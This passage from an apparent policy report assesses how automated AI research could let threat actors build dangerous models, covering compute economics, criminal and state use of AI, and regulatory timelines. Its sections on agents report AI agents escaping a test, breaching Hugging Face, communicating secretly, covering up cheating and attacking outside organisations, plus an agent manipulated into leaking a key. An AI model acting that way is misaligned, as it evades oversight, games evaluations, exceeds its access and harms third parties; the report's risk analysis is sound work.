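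research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table illustrates the formula for a group that gets 1,000 times as much research labour but no extra compute for experiments. It does not predict what any real group could do.

| How well labour replaces compute | σ | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Very easily | 2.58 | About 330 times |
| Fairly easily (a case known as Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | About 32 times |
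| Less easily | 0.83 | About 10 times |
| Poorly | 0.5 | About 2 times |
| Not at all | 0 | None |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula reduces to the square root of compute times labour, and the square root of 1,000 is about 32. At a σ of 0.5, even infinite labour could only double the result. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a limit similar to the Cobb-Douglas figure for a σ of 0.83, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeding up software progress only about 30-fold.

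Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, the Cobb-Douglas gain falls from 32-fold to 10-fold. The gains are also relative to the group's own starting point. A group that started with a thousandth of a frontier company's research effort would reach about 3 percent of the company's level after a 32-fold rise, even if the company automated none of its own research.

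### What the evidence says about substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. If companies switch heavily to compute when it becomes cheap relative to staff, the two are probably good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper and the companies switched to it, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

But models were growing too, so a realistic experiment needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute, they found that each experiment had become more expensive relative to staff, and their estimate of σ fell to about zero. This estimate implies that a thousand times the labour would be worthless, whereas the one based on raw compute implies it would be hugely valuable.

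Neither estimate is reliable, because both use only 27 observations and the authors had to guess many of the inputs. For instance, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 percent. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

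The best argument that research talent can easily substitute for computing power is that clever researchers need fewer and smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a group could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test requires. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that further research might improve this extrapolation.

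However, some improvements work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. Over three years, that would be about a 16-fold reduction at frontier scale and a 3-fold reduction at small scale. These estimates cover only initial training, but they suggest that small actors benefit less from the frontier's progress than the commonly used average declines in training costs imply.

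That gap might reflect what companies have chosen to look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and had little reason to look for methods that suit small budgets. A small group with many automated researchers would have reason to look for those methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling part of the dispute by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt that such experiments will reveal much soon. AI probably won't be able to do the whole research cycle for the next year or two, so returns to its work will diminish. Results from that period may reveal little about a model that can.

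### Three kinds of AI development

The estimates of about zero and 2.58 may matter less to a small group than to a frontier company, because the compute an experiment needs depends on what the researchers want to build. The costs of different kinds of AI development clearly differ widely, though nobody appears to have compared them directly.

**Training a model from scratch** takes by far the most compute if the model is to be broadly capable. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and if OpenAI's 2024 figures are typical, the experiments beforehand use several times as much compute as the final run. Automating the researchers' work would save relatively little money, because their salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The group would also have to monitor the training run.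 Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and quick interventions, and say there is little data on how well AI does it. Small specialised models take less compute because the experiments are small too, but the group still needs suitable data.

**Altering an existing model** means training it further for a particular purpose. The original developer has already paid for the training that produced most of the model's general ability, and the further experiments can need little compute. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, each repetition of one set of experiments on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters took about seven hours of one chip's time. A group with a few hundred chips could run many of these in a day. Altering the largest open models takes far more compute.

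AI can do a good part of this work. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note, however, that the smaller model's safety documentation doesn't mention this. AI can also help with data. An employee of a frontier company said at Toner and colleagues' workshop that he had used AI to create about a thousand practice environments for training models, far more than he could have built alone. This works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

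**Building agent software around a model** doesn't require training the model. Agent software gives a model tools, instructions and memory, and divides long jobs among several copies. A developer can improve the software by changing it, running the same model on test tasks and keeping the changes that raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which AI did this itself, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The main expense is running the model, which can add up when many copies work for a long time, but a group can rent the hardware as needed. Better software helps a model make fuller use of its abilities, but it probably can't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

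A small actor would therefore probably gain first from better agent software, and next from altering open models for tasks where success is easy to measure. Labour can replace compute most easily in these kinds of work, because each experiment needs little compute. The poor judgment that Kirgis and colleagues observed also does less damage when a score shows immediately whether a change has worked. Training a broadly capable model from scratch would come last, and might remain out of reach however many automated researchers the actor had. Until then, the best model it could steal or download would limit what it could build, and one new open-weight release might help it more than months of its own automated research.

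## Which threat actors could obtain such systems, and by what route?

Some actors can get much better models than others, and they also differ in motive, money and patience. Yet according to Zhang (2026), developers who test a model for misuse often don't state which attackers they have in mind. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing every threat actor by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time.

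Of these attributes, a research-capable model could supply technical skill and some knowledge. It could also do some of an organisation's work, because copies of it can divide up a job. It would not supply hardware or money, so the biggest gains should go to actors who have hardware, money and time but can't recruit AI researchers.

| Actor | Usual motive | Resources | Likely route | What automated research would add | Public evidence so far |
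|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individuals | Ideology, grievance or profit | Little money or hardware | Open weights, paid access | Technical skill, but few experiments | Direct misuse of chatbots |
| Criminal groups | Profit | Money, stolen computing power, customers | Open weights, paid or stolen accounts | Better tools to use and sell | Attack software built around existing models |
| Terrorist groups | Political violence | Varied, with few AI specialists | Paid access, open weights | Specialists they can't recruit | Direct misuse of chatbots |
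| Company insiders | Money, principle, grievance or coercion | The company's weights, code and perhaps chips | Theft, or secret use on company machines | Labour without colleagues' help | Apparently no case involving a research-capable model |
| State-backed groups | Espionage, sabotage, military advantage | Skilled hackers, money, hardware, time | All routes, including theft of weights and distillation | More research than their own staff could do | Theft of AI research, attempts to build attack software |
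| AI agents acting without authorisation | Unclear | Whatever systems they can reach | Already inside a developer's systems | A way to improve themselves or build successors | Break-ins during tests |

### Attack software built around other people's models

According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, assumes that every threat actor now uses AI in some way. Far fewer build their own AI systems, but some have begun to on a small scale.

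Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, a summary of findings published on 16 November 2026, says attackers now use software that, without human involvement, continuously scans updates to other programs, works out which flaw each update fixed and builds an attack on that flaw. The main evidence is a framework called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) reports that the framework used several language models, including frontier models and some running locally. The server also held data stolen from victims, and a comment in Russian described the project as a pilot.

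NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out limits to the finding. The framework targeted flaws that software makers had already fixed, which endanger only people who haven't installed the update. Google has not named the operator, said how many organisations were attacked, or shown that an attack written by the framework led to the data theft. The discovery is good evidence that somebody automated these steps, but weaker evidence that the automation worked well.

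Google's position had changed quickly. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in September Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that in November it still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only within the next three to six months. The two November claims are compatible if exploit_agent automates the steps between a published fix and an attack, while people still direct most of what follows. Google also has a commercial interest in the warning, since its summary promotes a new AI defence product.

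Instead of writing their own framework, many attackers use free tools that security professionals built to test networks. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, against banks, governments, hospitals and others since at least August. Google says the tools favour speed over stealth, which makes them easier to detect. AI also produces many supposed exploits that don't work. Hundreds of these appeared online after the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October, and defenders had to check them all.

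Building a framework of this kind is a modest form of AI development because all of the framework's underlying ability comes from models that other people trained. The operator therefore depends on the next commercial or open model release for a large improvement.

The next step up is altering an open model, which can cost as little as a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Training a broadly capable model from scratch costs at least several thousand times as much. Nothing in Google's findings suggests that the operator of exploit_agent tried either.

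However, attackers do use AI to build their frameworks. In the second quarter of 2026, an apparently profit-seeking attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used a coding chatbot to help build a multi-agent system, which then stole thousands of other organisations' login credentials. Planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours. This was indirect misuse in its simplest form. It was not automated research in any demanding sense, since Google does not report that the chatbot tested new methods or altered a model.

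There appears to be no public case of a malicious actor using automated research to build a dangerous model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that some underground services claimed to have their own models but relied on commercial ones. The lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring, because Google learns about attackers mainly from its own services, its clients' networks and servers that careless operators leave exposed. A group training a model on its own hardware might not show up in any of these until it attacked, and investigators might not be able to tell afterwards which model it had used.

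### Paying for AI with stolen accounts

Google considers the cost of the best models and powerful hardware one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing access. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud accounts and used the victims' computing power and AI allowances. Fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them. Thieves resell such access through underground shops, so buyers need no hacking skill. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during the year.

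Even METR, an organisation that studies AI risk, had access stolen this way. An attacker persuaded an agent at METR to reveal a key to a paid AI service, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the model use would have cost about $600,000, which is 200 times the $3,000 model budget each agent had in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment on open-ended research.

Criminals can obtain a lot of AI labour for very little money by stealing keys to AI services. They may not be able to use it for sustained research, because heavy use reveals the theft and the owner can cancel the key at any time. A stolen key also provides no chips for experiments, though a hijacked cloud account may provide both AI labour and chips for a while. Stolen access therefore suits short jobs, such as improving attack software or altering a small model, much better than a training run that lasts months.

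### State-backed groups and the weights themselves

State-backed groups have the best chance of stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a developer uses for machine learning. It estimates that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of succeeding at this, while the most capable states might have more than an 80 percent chance.

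Companies may not be ready for such attackers. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The report also cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters, whose summary Daily Sabah carried, could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

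If the Financial Times is right, the two companies roughly meet or narrowly miss the SL3 that Google DeepMind recommends for models that accelerate research, and fall short of the SL4 it recommends for models that fully automate research. DeepMind wrote these recommendations for its own thresholds, and Anthropic's figures suggest that full automation is still some way off, so the shortfall doesn't mean the companies are already breaking a rule. But SL3 offers no assurance against a leading state cyber agency.

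A company just below SL3 could probably reach it within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack, and RAND designed the controls for a company to introduce over 6 to 12 months. Automation may advance faster than that, given how quickly the AI-led share of Anthropic's research grew during 2026.

The publicly documented activity of state-backed groups falls short of stealing frontier weights. In February, Google (2026) said it had not observed such groups attacking frontier models directly. It had seen frequent attempts by private companies to extract models' abilities through their answers, a method called distillation. This is therefore a proven route for commercial rivals and a plausible one for states that could use those rivals' models.

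Chinese espionage groups have since come closer to AI development. According to the Israeli news site Ynet's account of Google's findings, a group called UNC6508 steals AI research from academic, medical and defence institutions in North America. It also installs open models in its victims' cloud accounts, which gives it free computing power and avoids monitoring by commercial AI services. Another China-linked group used Google's Gemini to design an automated attack framework, but had only attempted to build it when Google disabled its accounts. In November, Google found evidence that a China-linked group was building its own framework, probably for espionage.

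UNC6508 thus has several of the things a malicious AI developer would need: research it stole, models that nobody else controls, and other people's hardware. This shows that a state-backed group can acquire useful ingredients without breaking into OpenAI. It doesn't show that the group uses them to develop models, and university research is not the same as a frontier company's best methods.

Some state programmes are also short of excellent scientists or money. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme might gain almost as much from automated research as a non-state group would, and might be much better at stealing the systems that do it.

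### Insiders

An insider may not need to break in. An employee who secretly uses the company's own machines also has the tools and records that someone who stole only the weights would lack, but colleagues may notice the missing compute.

There appears to be no public case of an insider stealing a research-capable model or secretly using one to build a dangerous system. RAND nevertheless designed SL3 to defend against insiders as well as organised crime, so a company below SL3 may be unable to stop a determined employee. Insiders can also work for other actors in the table. A foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit or threaten an employee than to defeat the company's security from outside.

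Outsiders have also gained access to models that developers meant to restrict. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says that reports of such access in June 2026 helped persuade the White House to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The article does not identify who gained access, and using a model gives someone much less than having its weights would.

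### Terrorist groups and lone individuals

Terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading chatbots since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. According to the article, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, also used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

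The Houthi case shows AI replacing specialist labour, as the threat model predicts, but the product was ordinary software, not another AI system. The Boko Haram accounts rely on former members' memories, which can't show how much worse the group would have done without AI. None of the cases involved a mass-casualty attack.

Sceptics expect this modest pattern to continue. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open tools and won't develop frontier systems themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS quotes that article's view that many fears rest on speculation, so the two sources are not independent. Their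 argument that terrorists won't build frontier systems is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a reason to think they won't use dangerous ones, since a system that somebody else has made cheap and reliable would suit them well.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, works backwards from a hypothetical attack to what might have caused it. It counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that hurt nobody could qualify. These figures come from thresholds in some AI laws. Stephen Casper, one of the authors, explains the findings in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

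Casper and his colleagues predict that the first such event will probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model. They reason that a company with a closed model can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor conversations and ban suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures together work very well against consistent misuse, though not perfectly. Developers of open models have far fewer reliable options, and Casper says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that people have retrained not to refuse.

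The forecast also depends on how fast open models improve. Casper says they stay about six months behind closed ones, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber abilities. He therefore thinks an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He sees credible risks of a major event within months or a year or two, if not already. He is less sure about biological and chemical attacks because there is less open research on them.

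No event of this size has happened, so the forecast extrapolates from trends and from where safeguards are weakest. It is fairly likely to be right because it covers every open model and every poorly protected closed model. But it would be wrong if the attackers used a well-protected model. It also implies that they probably won't have stolen any weights.

Casper gives a figure relevant to indirect misuse. He says that retraining an open model, either to remove safeguards or to strengthen a harmful ability, costs a few thousand dollars at most, which a lone individual could afford. Such a person may still lack suitable data or the skill to tell whether the retraining worked. Automated research could help with both, so it might remove the main remaining obstacle to this kind of alteration.

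Closed models may be less well protected against misuse by terrorists than Casper's description suggests. The US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks when asked. Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help to users posing as attackers. The article argues that official testing focuses on cyber, biological and chemical dangers and does not systematically measure help with terrorism in general.

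Much less is known about lone individuals. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal with little technical skill who used Claude to build ransomware and sell it to others. But most of what is known about misuse comes from companies that can monitor their customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic's closed system helped it discover accounts using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic would not have seen this activity if the same people had run an open model at home, so the public record probably understates how much attackers use open models.

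### What the Hugging Face breach shows about AI agents

The OpenAI agents that escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, Khaama Press reports. METR, which investigated the breach for its August report, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents used message boards to communicate secretly and covered up their cheating. So AI agents can carry out a real, coordinated break-in that no human ordered.

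Whether the agents had any aim of their own is much less clear. METR concluded that they seemed mostly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which suggests that they took an assigned task much too far. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which says its authors have no special expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The break-in at Hugging Face was real either way, but motive affects what might happen next, because an agent that is only pursuing a better test score has little reason to build a dangerous model.

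*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic's Claude also attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic ran 141,006 tests that should have had no internet access, but in a handful of them an error let Claude reach the internet, where it attacked the organisations as if they were part of the test. Some of the breaches dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told the reporters that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. By October, Harvard Gazette reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems.

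None of the agents is publicly known to have copied its own weights to outside machines, kept itself running there for long or trained a stronger model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how investigators could detect AI systems that escape human control, judges that current systems have not fully demonstrated the abilities needed for the scenario it examines, but that the gap is narrowing rapidly. It also explains why the usual methods of tracking attackers work poorly on such systems. An agent has no network of human associates to map, its goals depend on training that outsiders may not see, and it could acquire resources in hours rather than the weeks a human campaign would take.

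Unlike outsiders, an AI agent inside a frontier company already runs on the company's hardware, and its work may give it access to research code and experiments. Access would therefore be the easiest of the threat model's four links for such an agent. It is uncertain whether the agent would ever pursue a harmful project and whether it could do so for long without anyone noticing.

### Ranking the actors

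The left-hand ranking below orders actors by how close their documented conduct comes to building or running AI systems for attacks. The right-hand ranking is conjecture about how well placed each actor would be to build a dangerous model if AI could do nearly all AI research.

| Rank | On present evidence | With much stronger automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups | State-backed groups |
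| 2 | State-backed groups | Company insiders |
| 3 | AI agents acting without authorisation | AI agents acting without authorisation |
| 4 | Terrorist groups | Criminal groups |
| 5 | Lone individuals | Terrorist groups |
| 6 | Company insiders | Lone individuals |

Criminals rank first today because they have used AI systems they built themselves against real victims, although the operator of exploit_agent is unknown and may not belong to this group. State-backed groups would probably overtake them as automation improved, because they are better at stealing model weights and can supply a project with hardware for years.

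Automated AI research increases the threat from insiders the most, because a model that could replace a whole research team would let an employee work without colleagues who might report the project. The threat from AI agents themselves is the least certain, because it depends on their goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

The ranking compares single actors, and there are far more individuals than intelligence agencies. If n actors each have an independent chance p of success, then:

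chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If building a dangerous model ever became cheap, lone individuals would matter a great deal because so many of them could try. As an illustration, if ten state-backed groups each had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. For ten thousand individuals with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each, it would be 63 percent.

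## Can laws, company policies and security standards respond in time?

Governments and companies have to prepare between the time a dangerous capability first appears at a leading developer and the time malicious actors get it. Pilz and colleagues call this the critical period. If someone steals the model's weights in the first week, there is almost no time to prepare. Otherwise, most malicious actors have to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability, which AISI estimates takes 4 to 7 months for cyberattacks.

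AISI counts from the leading closed model's release, so the full interval is longer. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, according to an account of AISI's views by the Russian business site Inc. Russia. Governments can use those extra months only if the company tells them what the model can do.

### Four to seven months on the calendar

If a company released a model with a new dangerous capability on 1 December 2026, an open model would match it between April and July 2027, by AISI's estimate. The table compares those dates with the timetables of four planned responses.

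| Response | Start | Months after release | Before open models catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's draft industry standards | Expected December 2026 | Less than 1 | Yes, but companies may ignore them |
| New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | 1 | Yes |
| The G20 agreement that Britain wants | November 2027 | 11 | No |
| Independent audits under the law Illinois' governor signed in July 2026 | 2028 | 13 or more | No |

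When Illinois' auditors start work, open models will probably have caught up with whatever the leaders release by June 2027, and perhaps by September.

The table is a little unfair to legislation, because a legislature passes a law once and the law then applies to every later capability. Once a law is in force, the speed of its routine procedures will matter more than the time it took to pass. California, for example, requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A company that discovered a dangerous capability just after sending a summary could wait almost three months to report it. Incidents have much shorter deadlines, usually 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but discovering that a model has a dangerous capability does not count as an incident.

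### When acceleration shortens the interval

Faster research at the leading companies does not by itself give defenders less time. If we measure the followers' gap in months of progress at the old pace, then:

interval = followers' gap ÷ followers' pace

The leader's pace is left out because the leader already has the capability. Its pace affects how far behind followers will be on later capabilities. The table starts with followers who are six months behind.

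| Leader's pace | Followers' pace | Interval for a capability the leader has today | Interval for one it reaches in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 months | 6 months |
| Double | Normal | 6 months | 18 months |
| Double | One and a half times normal | 4 months | 8 months |
| Double | Double | 3 months | 3 months |

If only the leader speeds up, defenders get more time for each capability but must handle twice as many. They lose time if automated research speeds up everyone, or if followers keep up by copying and distilling the leader's work.

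Some evidence suggests that the leading AI companies have sped up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate by October 2026. The newsletter's author, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, adds that Anthropic removed a lot of data from the public version of METR's findings. Some researchers at rival companies attribute the gains to rapid growth in Anthropic's compute. Independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration across the industry as of August.

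The evidence on followers is weaker. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that Zhipu AI will spend about 60 percent of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next model and a "fully self-training system". MiniMax says one of its models already runs training experiments and learns from the results. But Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in the same article that a shortage of compute still holds Chinese companies back.

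The blogger Zvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the Chinese open model was about six months behind the best closed models. The lag was smaller than before, but he wrote that "the months are denser now". If the leaders made those six months of progress at twice the old pace, followers still working at the old pace would need a year to match it. Kimi K3's unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so it gives no sign that automation had sped up their progress by July.

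### The AI Security Institute's warning

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is the British government's most direct warning about automated research. AISI's two directors wrote the letter, dated 29 November, and AISI published it the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors believe AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but are "highly uncertain". They also see "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

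According to Inc. Russia, which gives the fullest account of the evidence, AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. AI now plays a substantial part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research, though the company has not seen AI develop a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversees nearly six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

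De Zoete and Burnikell think automation could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027. They argue that even partial automation is risky, because agents may produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

It is uncertain when AI progress will speed up or by how much. Shortages of compute and training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow it. Many of the figures come from the developers themselves. Some of the work an agent does in six days may be wrong or redundant, so it shouldn't be counted as six days of useful research.

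Their main concern is control of AI systems, not theft or misuse by outsiders. Their most relevant point for proliferation is that some models may never go on sale, so officials could learn very late, or never, what the leading companies can do.

### Where the rules fall short

Six laws and agreements matter most here.

| Rule | Legal force | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding for models on the EU market | Since August 2025 |
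| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large frontier developers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding on large frontier developers | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' law | Binding | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed September 2026 |

**Internal use.** The EU Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover a model that only does research inside the company. Companies that sign the Code accept somewhat more duties. In August, METR (2025) wrote a sample safety framework along these lines that limits unmonitored internal access to unreleased weights. In November, about two months after California passed its law, METR added reports on the risks of internal use to the framework.

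California's law is the strongest of the six on internal use, but it defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as help with mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. Skill at AI research isn't listed, so a company could leave indirect misuse out of its summaries without obviously breaking the law. The Code covers this better because it includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider. New York largely follows California. Illinois' auditors could check whether a company's account of its internal use is accurate, but not before 2028.

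**Measures of automation.** *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) finds no systematic reporting of how much research AI does, how much compute it directs, or how many improvements come from its ideas. Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports days of agent work per researcher, so nobody can tell from these figures which company's research is more automated. Neither the EU nor California prescribes a measure.

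Some of what the public knows about automated AI research comes from disclosures made for other reasons. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic disclosed that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A company with no plans to sell shares would not have had to make such a filing.

**Security of weights.** No law in force requires a specific security level such as SL3. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models, and California requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a company could comply with either and still be vulnerable to theft by a state. METR's sample framework exempts a model from weight protection if a better open-weight model is available. This is reasonable for general ability, since a thief could download the better model instead, but a comparison of general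 ability could wrongly exempt a specialised model that is unusually good at AI research.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can remove an open-weight model from official sites, but not from the machines of people who have already downloaded it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes how a site took down the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 after people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material, yet copies still circulate widely. AISI reported in December 2025 that developers had made less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

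The White House accord applies only to the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No Chinese developer signed it, and courts cannot enforce it.

British testing also depends on companies choosing to cooperate. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI. A company can therefore give AISI data for a warning but still not let it test a model.

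In China, a national standards committee warned in September that the most powerful models may evade safeguards and resist being switched off. The Bulgarian news site Actualno also cites a SemiAnalysis count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6 percent, or about 31, had published safety test results. The companies may have run other tests, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished results. President Xi Jinping strongly endorsed open source in July, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing has any way to stop a dangerous model before a company publishes its weights.

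### The exceptions in Google DeepMind's framework

Once a model crosses a research threshold, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework requires approval of the model's safeguards before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. The company could therefore continue to train a model whose safeguards had failed review. The model could not take over the research on its successor without approval, because DeepMind counts automating its own research as high-risk internal use. But further training could still make the model more useful to anyone who stole it.

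Security conditions do apply during development, and DeepMind can satisfy them in any of three ways:

- reach the recommended security level;
- judge its security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies give similar models;
- decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate research. But if it had such a model and its rivals protected similar ones only at SL3, DeepMind could cite them as a reason to do the same. The rivals could then cite DeepMind, so every company would be following the industry norm and none would have to reach SL4 first.

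DeepMind argues that strict security works only if the whole industry adopts it. That is a good reason for a common rule, but SL3 would still not be sufficient against a state.

The timing of DeepMind's assessments is also a problem. The company promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment, but not before its first internal use. A model crosses the acceleration threshold only once its use has sped up AI progress substantially. DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to give earlier notice, but it may move them if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous.

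Governments may hear even later. DeepMind says it aims to inform them if a model crosses a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If DeepMind thought its safeguards were working, it could decide not to tell them. But a less careful company might publish a similar model six months later, and governments would need to know about DeepMind's model to prepare for that.

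### DeepSeek's conditions for open release

DeepSeek has long published its models' weights, and a year ago Transformer found no sign that it had tested its latest model for safety before release. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy that could keep its most capable models closed. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns a level to each model in each area. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from a Chinese technology news site, describes the levels:

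| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against safety "red lines", strict mitigation, explicit approval, tests without guardrails, and possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

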